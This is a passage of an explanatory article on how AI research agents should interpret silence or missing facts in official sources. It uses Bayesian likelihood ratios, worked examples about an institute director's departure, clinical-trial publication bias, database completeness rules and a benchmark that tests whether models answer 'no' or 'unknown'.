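# How AI research agents should reason about gaps in official sources

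## What is a gap in an official source, and why do gaps arise?

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches and reads what it finds before answering a question. When people ask about an institution, such as a company, ministry or university, the agent often begins with what that institution has published. An official source is a record that the institution issues, such as its website or annual report, or one that a public body must keep, such as a company register or a table of deaths by cause. A gap is a fact that is relevant to the question but missing from that source. Gaps matter because an agent that finds nothing must still decide whether to answer "no", "probably not" or "unknown".

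### How a research agent works, and why it starts from official pages

Overviews of the field describe much the same loop for research agents. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes it as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides it into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. The agent turns the user's question into a short query, receives a list of web addresses, opens some, and writes the next query based on what it has read. OpenAI's guide for developers lists the actions logged during a run, which are searching, opening a page and finding something within a page. A run can take tens of minutes, and the developer can cap the number of actions. The agent therefore stops searching whether or not it has found everything.

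Each query shows an agent only a small part of the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. When ChatGPT searched, it issued about three queries per prompt and got back about 14 web addresses for each, while DeepSeek's search engine returned between five and six. The first query took most of its words from the conversation. Later queries took more words from earlier results and grew more specific about dates, places and names. Most of these conversations were everyday chats, and a long research job would involve more searching. But the same pattern probably holds there, so an agent whose first results are an institution's own pages will tend to phrase its next queries in the institution's terms.

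The first results may be the institution's own pages partly because developers ask for them. *REDSearcher* (2026) and *SearchSwarm* (2026), two systems built for long searches, have nearly identical instructions to prioritize primary sources and prefer official documentation, although "high-quality journalism" is on the same list. *DUET* (2026) has a stricter rule for company figures. The agent should favour filings and official disclosures. It may use a secondary source only when it can retrieve no primary one, and must then name the source and treat it as less reliable. Read literally, that rule could stop an agent from using a secondary source when an official page loads but lacks the fact, though the same instructions also tell it to act when a needed figure is missing. OpenAI's sample instructions for product and travel research likewise favour "official or primary websites" over aggregators.

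Such rules exist for a good reason. The software developer Simon Willison quotes engineers at the AI company Anthropic, whose human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, sites written to rank high in search engines, over better sources that ranked lower. Adding rules about source quality to the instructions helped. But the better sources in that account were academic PDFs and personal blogs, and personal blogs are not official sources. Grading schemes can give official sources more weight. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which scores the sources that AI systems cite, gives official bodies a 4 or a 5 across subjects from education to travel, and individual coding blogs a 2.

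The models may also lean this way without being told to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or organization. They attributed each table to a made-up source and measured how much the attribution shifted the model's choice. The models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. The models were fairly small and are now a generation or more old. The experiment also tested only conflicts, where both sources give a value. An official page with no value creates no conflict, so nothing in the text prompts the model to weigh that page against anything else.

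AI search tools cite official sources less consistently than the instructions would suggest. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, government sites received 22.6% of the 10,959 citations in English, level with commercial health sites, and news media received 0.7%. The 25 most cited domains in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) include the US Environmental Protection Agency, the White House and the United Nations, but Wikipedia is first and Reddit fourth. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) counted about 160,000 citations, of which 28.8% went to news media, 12.9% to the official sites of brands and companies, and 4.5% to government. AI search tools do tend to favor official sources, but how strongly depends on the subject, the language and the search engine as well as on the instructions.

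### Five reasons for finding nothing

Five terms help to distinguish the questions that follow. The scope of a source is the period, population and kind of fact that it is about. A question also has a scope, which may differ from the source's. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts that a source contains: if 100 firms closed last year and a register lists 80 of them, its coverage of closures is 80%. Silence means that a source does not mention a fact that someone is looking for. Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search has found. If an agent finds 40 of the 80 closures in the register, its recall is 40%, because 100 firms closed. Calibration is how closely the probabilities an agent gives match how often its statements are true: if an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

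Suppose a user asks a research agent whether the director of a public research institute has left. The agent reads the leadership page, the news items and the latest annual report on the institute's website, and finds no mention of a departure. This could have happened in five ways.

1. The event did not happen. The director is still in post, and there was nothing to report.
2. It happened and nobody recorded it. The director told the chair of the board in a conversation and stopped coming in, and no document exists yet.
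3. Somebody recorded it, but nobody published the record. A resignation letter sits in a personnel file.
4. Somebody published it where the agent's tool cannot reach. An insider newsletter ran the story behind a paywall, say, or the board's minutes are online as a scanned PDF that the tool cannot parse. Users can also cause this themselves. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains how to restrict a search to chosen websites, and an agent restricted to the institute's own site will never see the trade press.
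5. The agent could have reached it and missed it. The story was in the ninth result and the agent opened four, or the article called the director "the institute's head" and the query did not.

All five can look the same in the agent's log, which shows a query, some pages and no mention of the director's departure. But they call for different next steps. More searching can find a missed article, but not a letter in a personnel file, which somebody would have to ask for. If the director never left, more searching is wasted effort.

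Research agents miss material often enough that they should seriously consider this as an explanation for an apparent gap. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists that compared several deep research tools, warned that a single report from one of these tools captures only a fraction of the relevant literature. The tools also differed in which research fields they covered, so the articles a reader would see depended partly on the tool.

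Human researchers also have to tell an unpublished record from one they have overlooked. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, looked for journal articles on drug trials that they knew had taken place. For two of the drugs, they could not find an article for every trial. Before counting the missing articles as unpublished, they checked recent reviews based on searches of other databases. One review team had contacted the manufacturer, and employees of the manufacturer had written another review. Since these reviewers had not found the articles either, a faulty search was no longer a likely explanation.

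### A case in which the official record was the fuller one

Official sources can be more complete than journals, as they were in the best-known comparison in medicine. In an earlier study with the same main title, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. They then searched the journals for each trial.

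| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. The effect size, which expresses the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journal figure was about a third higher. For individual drugs, it was 11% to 69% higher.

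The journals covered 69% of the trials overall, but 97% of the positive trials and only 39% of the others, even counting articles that presented a failed trial as a success. A single coverage figure can hide that a source is nearly complete for one kind of fact and nearly useless for another. When the missing cases differ systematically from the ones present, reading more of the same source does not correct the bias.

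The FDA's files were fuller because a company that wants approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the plan of each study before the study begins. The company cannot later hide the trial's existence or swap the outcome it was meant to measure. Journals had no such rule, so a disappointing result could go unpublished because its author didn't submit it or because an editor rejected it. The 2008 study could not establish which had happened.

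The pattern has weakened since then. In the 2022 study, which covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, all 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a pooled article with a positive result. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. The problem also extends beyond antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical indications.

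Even the regulator's record had gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used FDA data on six antidepressants, requested under the US Freedom of Information Act. The FDA's release lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of them sound studies in which the drug had failed to beat placebo by a statistically significant margin. The figures for four of the nine came from the register on the website of the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline. The 2008 results might lead one to expect a public agency's data to fill gaps in a company's register, rather than the other way round.

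### Why institutions leave things out

The simplest cause of a gap is that nobody has to report. The US government opened a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, the registration rate rose by 73% within five months, according to Turner and colleagues' 2022 study. A 2007 law then required registration for many trials, but enforcement was lax, and by the time of that study more than $5 billion in fines had gone uncollected. Even when reporting is mandatory, an agent should therefore check whether anyone enforces the rule.

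Some gaps arise because a source has a narrow scope and leaves out facts that the institution never set out to record. For example, the FDA's approval files contain the trials a company ran before approval but not those it ran afterwards. An agent that searched only those files for a later trial would find nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that no such trial exists.

Misclassification is harder to spot because the record exists but is under the wrong heading. Official counts miss deaths caused by police partly because the people who fill in death certificates assign some of them to other causes. Similarly, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* traced 105 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files to the journals. It found that ten negative trials were reported as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or switched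 the main outcome with a secondary one, which readers could not have known without the FDA's reviews.

Some gaps are only delays. *Verified Misguidance* rates official software documentation 4 instead of 5 because it "may lag behind practical usage patterns". In the invented example, the institute might wait to announce the departure until the board has met and appointed an acting director. The website would be out of date for those weeks, even though nobody had decided to conceal anything.

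Legal caution causes longer gaps. If the director left after a dispute, the two sides may have signed an agreement that limits what either can announce, and the institute's lawyers may advise against posting anything. Outsiders can seldom document this, because the same caution usually keeps the institute from explaining why it posted nothing.

Gaps also arise because an organization benefits from withholding information. The company behind the newer antidepressant vilazodone ran five trials with negative results, and none appeared in a journal. Independent reviewers found the results in the FDA's files and called them "astonishingly unfavorable". Employees of the company that makes another drug, desvenlafaxine, wrote a review that cited an unpublished negative trial as "data on file". That phrase confirms that a record exists and that the public cannot see it.

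Finally, institutions remove information from their web pages. An agent that opens a page ordinarily sees only the current version. If the institute deletes the director's name from its leadership page without posting a notice, the agent has to compare the page with an older copy to detect the change.

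## When is silence evidence that something did not happen?

An agent may find no mention of the director's departure on the institute's website. How much this should change its opinion depends on how likely the silence would be if the director had left and how likely it would be if the director were still in post.

### Silence in Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability after an observation. Call the departure H and the silence S. The probability of H before the search is the prior, and P(H | S), the probability of H given the silence, is the posterior. The theorem relates them:

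P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

The same equation holds for "not H", the claim that the director has not left. Dividing the equation for "not H" by the one for H removes P(S) and leaves:

P(not H | S) / P(H | S) = [P(not H) / P(H)] × [P(S | not H) / P(S | H)]

The left side is the odds against a departure after the search, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is if the director stayed than if the director left. Silence is evidence against a departure exactly when this ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1, the silence leaves the odds unchanged. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) illustrates this last case with Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot in orbit around the sun, too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have evidence of the teapot whether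 or not it existed, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's mind.

Sources seldom report a departure that did not take place, so P(S | not H) is usually close to 1. It isn't always exactly 1. In December 2012, for example, the website of *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who was alive. But if the agent treats P(S | not H) as 1, it only has to estimate m, the probability that it would have seen a mention if the event had happened. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / (1 − m).

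| m | Belief in "did not happen", from 20% | from 50% | from 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 53% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 59% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. A user who has heard a credible rumour might start at a 20% chance that the director is still in post, and a user with no reason for suspicion might start at 85%. With m at 0.3, the same silence leaves the first user fairly sure that the director has gone and the second fairly sure that the director has stayed.

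### The slogan about absence of evidence

On this analysis, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever the ratio is above 1. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to a dispute among British geologists in the 1890s. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates, who used boulders as anchors, brought over some of the foreign rocks found in England. If a great glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves where it stops? Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few.

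Bell's two positions are compatible if a missing moraine is unsurprising and missing traces of a whole sea are very surprising. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves more generally that failing to find evidence for a hypothesis is evidence against it, given three assumptions. The reasoner must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take all background knowledge into account. For example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but it stops being evidence if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks.

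The institute's lawyers could stop it from mentioning a dispute on its website. An agent that learns of a dispute and a confidential settlement should therefore expect the website to be silent whether or not the event in question happened, and should give that silence almost no weight.

The proof also requires a search. Someone who has not looked for tracks will not see any, whether or not a bear came by, so the ratio is 1. An agent that never opened the institute's news archive therefore has no evidence from it, even though the agent's log does not mention a departure.

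Stephens establishes the direction of the change but not its size. By Brewer's account, the philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2009 that absence is strong evidence where a find was highly likely and very weak evidence where it was not, and thought the slogan survives because people treat a small difference as no difference. For example, the coelacanth, a fish missing from the fossil record since the Cretaceous period, turned up alive near South Africa in 1938. The missing fossils were evidence against its survival, but far weaker evidence than palaeontologists had supposed.

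Logic textbooks have long listed a related argument, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy. It infers that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute the weakness of that argument to its content, since the available tests have little power to detect ghosts and the prior probability of ghosts is low. An argument of the same form about a drug can be good. If thorough trials would have revealed a toxic effect and none appeared, the drug is probably not toxic.

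A mention in an official source usually tells an agent more than silence does. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares positive and negative evidence using two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and selectivity is the probability of a negative result when it is false. The paper shows that, from a prior of 50%, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one if selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Official websites generally meet these conditions. Suppose a website announces 30% of departures and wrongly announces a departure in 1% of the cases where there was none. An announcement then raises the probability of a departure from 50% to 97%, while silence lowers it only to 41%.

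People's intuitions roughly follow this pattern. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated arguments from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, so participants evidently did not treat arguments from missing evidence as worthless. Source reliability made a larger difference, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21.

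### McGrew's chain, extended to a search tool

It helps to estimate m in parts. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed three questions for historians, which Milstead adopts in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event had happened, how probable is it that the source's author would have noticed it? If the author had noticed it, how probable is it that they would have recorded it? If they had recorded it, how probable is it that the record would have survived and reached today's historians? Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the three can be multiplied.

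The product falls quickly. Three links at 0.9 give 0.73, which raises a 50% belief that the event did not happen to 79%. Three links at 0.67 give 0.30, which raises it only to about 59%. A historian might call each of those links "more likely than not" and still have an argument that barely changes the belief. The product is a minimum for the chance that evidence would have reached the historian, because it might have arrived by some other path.

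A research agent needs two more links. The record must be among the documents the search tool can return, and the agent's query must find it. If each of the five links has a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.59, and the belief that the event did not happen rises to 71%, instead of 79% with three links.

The chain also gets longer when one source is known only through another. Milstead's example is an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Papias, a second-century bishop, wrote works that are now lost. The church historian Eusebius described them and did not report that Papias mentioned the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels concluded that Papias had not known those Gospels. His argument needs three links for Papias and three more for Eusebius. If each link has a probability of 0.95, a 50% belief in his conclusion rises to 79%, but if each is 0.6, the belief stays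 close to 50%. The same problem arises when an agent reads a news aggregator's summary of the trade press and finds nothing about the director. For a story to appear there, the trade press had to report it and the aggregator had to pick it up.

### The director's departure, with numbers

Suppose an institute's director has left. The probabilities here are invented but plausible. The institute almost certainly knows about the departure (0.99), but the probability that it would have announced the news on its website by now is only 0.4, because delays and legal caution can hold an announcement back. If it did publish the news, the page is probably still up (0.95). The probability that a search engine has indexed the page and the agent's query finds it is 0.8.

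0.99 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.30

If silence is certain when the director stayed, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4. This raises the probability that the director stayed from 50% to 59%. An agent that concluded that the director stayed would be wrong about four times in ten.

Searching the same website further would hardly help. Even a perfect search, with the last link raised from 0.8 to 1, would bring the belief only to 62%. The weak link is publication, and no query can find an announcement that the institute never made. Because the product can never exceed its smallest factor, an agent should first find the weakest link and consider whether it can strengthen it. The agent can rephrase a weak query, but if the weak link is publication, it needs another source.

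Suppose, then, that the agent can also read an insider newsletter. If the director had left, the probability that the newsletter would have carried the news and that the agent would have seen it is 0.72. The newsletter has nothing either. If the two silences are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more and no less likely once it is settled whether the director left, the agent can multiply them:

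0.70 × 0.28 = 0.20

The likelihood ratio is now about 5, and the belief rises to 84%. Most of the increase comes from the newsletter, which alone would have raised the belief to 78%.

### When two silent sources share a cause

Independence is a strong assumption here. Suppose the newsletter's staff only rewrite the announcements that the institute's press office sends out and also posts on the website. The probability of 0.72 then applies only to departures that the press office has announced. If the director left, there is a 60% chance that the office announced nothing, in which case neither source will mention the departure. In the other 40% of cases, the agent finds nothing only if it misses the story in both places, with a probability of 0.24 for the website and 0.28 for the newsletter.

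0.604 + 0.396 × 0.24 × 0.28 = 0.63

The belief now reaches 61% instead of 84%. The second silence adds about two percentage points, and a hundred more newsletters of the same kind would not raise the belief above 62%.

The loss is smaller if the newsletter also has its own informants. If it carries 72% of all departures, including every one that the agent would have found on the website, the website's silence adds nothing once the agent knows the newsletter is silent, and the belief that no departure occurred stands at 78%. Dependence between the two sources can even strengthen the evidence. If the newsletter's reporters concentrate on departures that institutes would rather not announce, it might carry 80% of those that the agent could not find on the website. The probability that both sources would be silent about a departure then falls to 0.14, and the belief rises to 88%.

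| How the newsletter gets its news | Belief that the director has not left |
|---|---|
| (website alone) | 59% |
| Only from the press office | 61% |
| Own informants, plus everything the agent would find on the website | 78% |
| Independently of the website | 84% |
| Mainly from departures the website lacks | 88% |

An agent that counts silent sources without asking where they get their information could give any of the last four answers from the same search log. Before multiplying, it should check what the second source has published. A newsletter whose stories all quote press releases is a poor second source, even if it has reported many departures.

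### Silence that supports the claim

In the cases so far, the likelihood ratio has been 1 or more. When it is below 1, silence is evidence that the event did happen. The most common case is a failure to deny an accusation. If someone accuses their partner of an affair and the partner doesn't answer, the silence strongly suggests guilt, because an innocent partner would probably have denied it.

Young and colleagues model this with a source that has a motive, some knowledge, and some degree of pressure to be accurate. A source that wants to deny a claim it believes is true lies when the pressure is low and stays silent when it is high. Silence from a source with a motive to deny a claim therefore suggests that the source believes the claim. This inference is weaker if the source may not know whether the claim is true.

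They tested the model on 325 British participants, who read about a politician ignoring a question on the effects of a tax reform. The eight scenarios varied whether the politician was the finance minister or a junior member, whether the question came in a parliament where lying was illegal or from a journalist in the street, and whether "yes" would have been the welcome answer. Participants took silence to mean that the unwelcome answer was true, and they were more confident of this when the politician was well informed and forbidden to lie. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the scenarios. This is good evidence about how people reason, but the study did not test whether the unwelcome answer is usually true when real politicians stay silent.

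An agent should treat a press office's failure to answer a question differently from a web page with no announcement. Suppose a trade journalist asks the institute whether its director has left and gets no reply. If the director were still there, the office would probably have said so, so the chance of silence might be 10%. If the director had left, it might be 60%. An agent that initially thought the departure 50% likely should then raise its estimate to 86%. But if the institute never comments on staff, both chances are close to 100% and the silence is almost no evidence either way. The agent should therefore look for earlier cases where the institute denied a rumour.

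### "I would have heard about it by now"

People make the same inference without numbers every day. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used its common wording as the title of a 2011 essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Goldberg sets five conditions for relying on the inference. In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García explains them with the example of a New Yorker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses the claim because no newspaper has reported it. The conditions would apply to the director's departure as follows.

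1. A source exists that is disposed to report such matters. Some publication, official or not, has to follow changes at the top of research institutes.
2. The source covers them reliably, which means that it both uncovers and publishes them.
3. It has had enough time.
4. It is silent.
5. The hearer would have received the report. For an agent, this means that the tool can return the article and that the query would find it.

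If all five hold, Goldberg regards the resulting belief as reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided it is true and not merely by luck. Justification is separate and requires the hearer to be sensitive to the social conditions that make the five likely to hold, such as how news organizations work. The New Yorker would still be justified if her newspapers happened to be unable to report on wars during that one hour, because her assumption about them is usually correct.

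Most of the list corresponds to links in McGrew's chain, but the chain has no separate link for time, so an agent can account for it in the publication link. If the director left last week, the probability that the website would have the news by now might be 0.1 instead of 0.4, and silence would raise the belief that the director has not left from 50% to only 52%. If the departure was a year ago and the probability is 0.9, the same silence raises it to 76%. An agent should therefore establish the date of the supposed event before interpreting the silence.

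The second condition is the easiest to misjudge, because a source can be reliable on one subject and poor on another. Bayruns García imagines a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example the claim is true, but prejudice made newspapers less likely to uncover and print such stories, and the structure of society made the stories that did appear less likely to reach him. If his newspaper covered baseball thoroughly, as it may well have, the same inference about a stadium would have been justified. Similarly, the medical journals in the previous section were nearly complete for positive antidepressant trials but not for the others. So if an institute promptly announces new appointments, an agent shouldn't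 infer that it would also have announced a dismissal.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge the first three conditions into one, which they call epistemic coverage, meaning that the source tracks whether the claim is true and makes the relevant evidence available in time. They argue that under good coverage, for a high proportion of claims in a field, a person who relies on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true.

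When coverage is good, a claim for which the person has no evidence is probably false. Its negation is then probably true, so by the same equivalence the person has evidence for the negation. Lacking enough evidence to justify belief in a claim therefore amounts to having enough evidence to justify disbelief. This holds only if the proportion covered is high, and the institute's website in the example would have shown the agent 30% of departures, which is far too low.

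They also accept a condition from the philosopher Axel Gelfert, that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A national news agency may depend on a global one, which depends on a reporter on the spot. Silence at the end of such a chain can come from a break anywhere along it, as with Papias and Eusebius.

Other philosophers have studied how this inference works in arguments between people. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of the logician Douglas Walton's view that rules of dialogue determine when an argument may close. Good coverage justifies dismissing a surprising claim with little discussion. Bondy (2026), in *Arguments from Ignorance, Coverage, and Bubbles*, responds to Hundleby and examines the limits of such dismissals, especially for people in an epistemic bubble, a set of sources that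 leaves out relevant information. Someone in a bubble can sincerely but wrongly believe "I would have heard," and consulting more sources from inside the bubble will seem to confirm that belief.

A user who restricts an agent to the institute's own website puts it in a bubble. An agent can also create a bubble unintentionally if its queries keep reusing the institute's vocabulary from pages it has already read. In both cases, the fifth condition fails for any report outside the bubble, and the agent cannot discover this by rereading what it has found.

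### Can anyone know these probabilities?

The calculations above rest on numbers that nobody measured. John Lange raised this objection in a 1966 article on the argument from silence, which Milstead quotes. Lange thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to determine the empirical probabilities involved", since the event may be the only one of its kind. In that case, a historian has no similar events from which to count how often ancient authors mentioned them.

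Milstead accepts that objective probabilities are unavailable in such cases, but replies that a reasonable range is enough. Milstead's method is to take the highest and lowest probabilities anyone could reasonably accept and see how much the conclusion changes. Milstead uses a range of 0.8 to 0.95 for the chance that Papias and Eusebius would each have noticed which Gospels the early church considered authoritative. Lange also expected historians to keep using "their hunches".

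In the director example, this reply works well for one source and less well for two. The chance of publication might be 0.2 to 0.6 and the chance of indexing and finding 0.6 to 0.95, with narrower ranges for noticing (0.95 to 1) and for the page staying up (0.9 to 1). The product then lies between 0.10 and 0.57, and the belief that the director has not left lies between 53% and 70%. That range is precise enough to show that the website's silence cannot justify a "no". Adding an independent newsletter with a range of 0.5 to 0.85 raises the belief to between 69% and 94%, which could mean anything from "probably not" to something close to "no". With both sources, the agent needs better numbers or should give the range.

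Lange's objection is also weaker for modern institutions than for ancient history. Directors of research institutes leave regularly, so an agent can find a dozen departures in other sources and count how many the institutes announced, and how soon. Even this rough count is better than a hunch, provided that the known cases resemble the suspected one. How often institutes announce retirements, for example, is a poor guide to whether they would announce a dismissal.

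Geologists also judge whether a record would have survived by checking whether similar records survive from before and after the gap. Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, argues that the Earth had little plate movement between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago, because certain rocks that form when plates collide are missing from that period. Critics answer that erosion or heat could have destroyed the rocks. Stern replies that evidence of plate movement survives from both before and after the gap, so it should have survived from the middle as well. If an institute announced departures in 2019 and in 2025, an agent could likewise reason that any announcements made between those years should have survived. In both cases, though, something may have destroyed only the records from the middle period, such as a website redesign that deleted three years of the institute's news.

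Brewer thinks geologists are right to argue from absence even where a find was never likely, because treating the absence as evidence forces both sides to spell out and test their assumptions about how rocks form and vanish. For a research agent, this is a good reason to investigate even when silence is only weak evidence, for example by checking whether the institute's site has a gap in its archive. The agent should still change its probability only as much as the likelihood ratio allows.

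## How can an agent tell whether a record covers the whole question?

If a register were certain to list every director who left, a missing entry would prove that the director had stayed. Few records are complete in general, but many are complete within certain limits, such as one year, one office or all awards above a certain size. An agent has to work out what those limits are and whether the whole question falls within them.

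### Closed worlds, open worlds and completeness statements

Database researchers have two standard rules for reading a missing entry. The closed-world assumption treats whatever a record does not list as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a small database about the physicist Marie Curie that lists her citizenship as Polish. If someone asks whether Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown".

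Neither rule works everywhere. The example database also lacks Curie's Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so an agent using the closed-world rule would wrongly deny all three. The open-world rule avoids these errors, but an agent that follows it can never conclude "no" from a missing entry. According to the survey, the closed-world rule is reasonable where an organization controls what goes on the list, such as a company's employees or a university's enrolled students. The open-world rule is better for large databases that people or programs compile from the web.

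Another option from database research is to treat some parts of a database as closed and the rest as open. A crude version is to assume that if the database has one value for a property, it has them all. According to the survey, this is often true in practice, but it would fail for Curie's citizenships.

A completeness statement is more precise. It is a claim that nothing is missing from one specified part of the database. It can be written as σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ), where σ is a selection such as "people whose doctoral work Curie advised", K is the database, and Kⁱ is an imaginary ideal database that contains every true fact. If the statement is true and the database lists eight people, a reader can conclude that Curie did not advise the physicist Louis de Broglie, who is not among them. The reader still can't conclude anything about her awards, but a known total helps with those. If Curie received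 37 awards and the database lists two, its coverage of her awards is 2/37, or about 5%.

Completeness only makes sense when the question has a definite set of answers. The survey's counterexample is Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin, but eating chocolate may or may not count as one. Similarly, no list of an institute's "controversies" can be complete until somebody decides what counts as a controversy.

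In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built completeness statements into an early software agent for the Unix operating system. When the agent ran the command that lists every file in a folder, it stored the file names and a note that the list was complete. If it later had to decide whether a file not on its list was in the folder, it answered "false" if it had such a note and "unknown" if it didn't.

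The notes also saved work. If the agent had asked Alaska Airlines for a flight under $80 and knew that the airline provided information on all its flights, it had no reason to ask travel agents about the same flights. The agent had to withdraw a note when a change could make it false. For example, if it knew the length of every file in a folder and then moved a new file in, it might no longer know every length. A research agent could keep similar notes, such as "complete list of board members as of 3 March".

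### The record's scope must contain the question's scope

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that read ordinary text. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence does not mention the fact, "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(E) includes everything the question asks about (S(q) ⊆ S(E)). Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

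In the main example, the agent is asked whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The agent sees three versions of the same list of titles, and none contains the phrase.

| Where the titles come from | Complete for its own scope? | Does that scope contain the question's? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search of all tracks | No | Yes | Unknown |
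| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The third version is the easiest to get wrong because the index is official and complete for the main track. But it doesn't cover workshop papers, and one of those could have the phrase in its title. The agent can still give a useful partial answer by saying that no main-track paper has the phrase in its title and that it doesn't know about the other tracks.

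Public registers of grants often cover only some awards. Norway keeps one for state aid, meaning government support for businesses. According to the Brønnøysund Register Centre's *About the State Aid Register*, authorities must register awards of €100,000 or more under the schemes the register covers, and may register smaller ones. Suppose a user asks whether a firm received any such aid in 2024, and the agent finds no entry. The answer is "unknown", because the firm could have received €60,000 that nobody registered. If the question is only about awards of €100,000 or more, the missing entry justifies "no", provided the authorities comply. An agent that sees a few voluntary entries for €40,000 might wrongly assume that the register contains all awards of that size.

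The European Union has a newer register for small awards, known as de minimis aid. Wallonie Entreprendre (2026), a public investment body in Belgium, tells companies that the register shows all the small aid they have received since 1 January 2026, whichever authority granted it. But the EU usually caps such aid at €300,000 over three years, so whether a company is under the cap depends partly on awards made before the register began. Authorities are therefore in effect applying the containment rule when they still ask companies to declare what they received in the past three years. *New European Commission eAid Register*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, explains that the register may replace these declarations once it holds three years of awards.

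A register's scope can also change. CPA Ireland's *Update to State Aid Transparency Requirements* (2024) reported that the publication threshold for one category of EU aid had fallen from €500,000 to €100,000. A €200,000 award made under the old rule could therefore be absent even though a similar one would appear under the new rule. The European Commission also lets member states publish larger awards on a national or regional website instead of in its central database, so an agent that has searched only the database can't rule out an award.

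### How well language models apply the rule

Min and colleagues' benchmark, CROWN-QA, measures whether models can tell a justified "no" from an "unknown". Its larger part consists of 2,500 synthetic pairs. The two items in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the description of what the evidence covers. In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence is three other titles. The correct answer is "no" if those titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings and "unknown" if they come from the "highlights digest".

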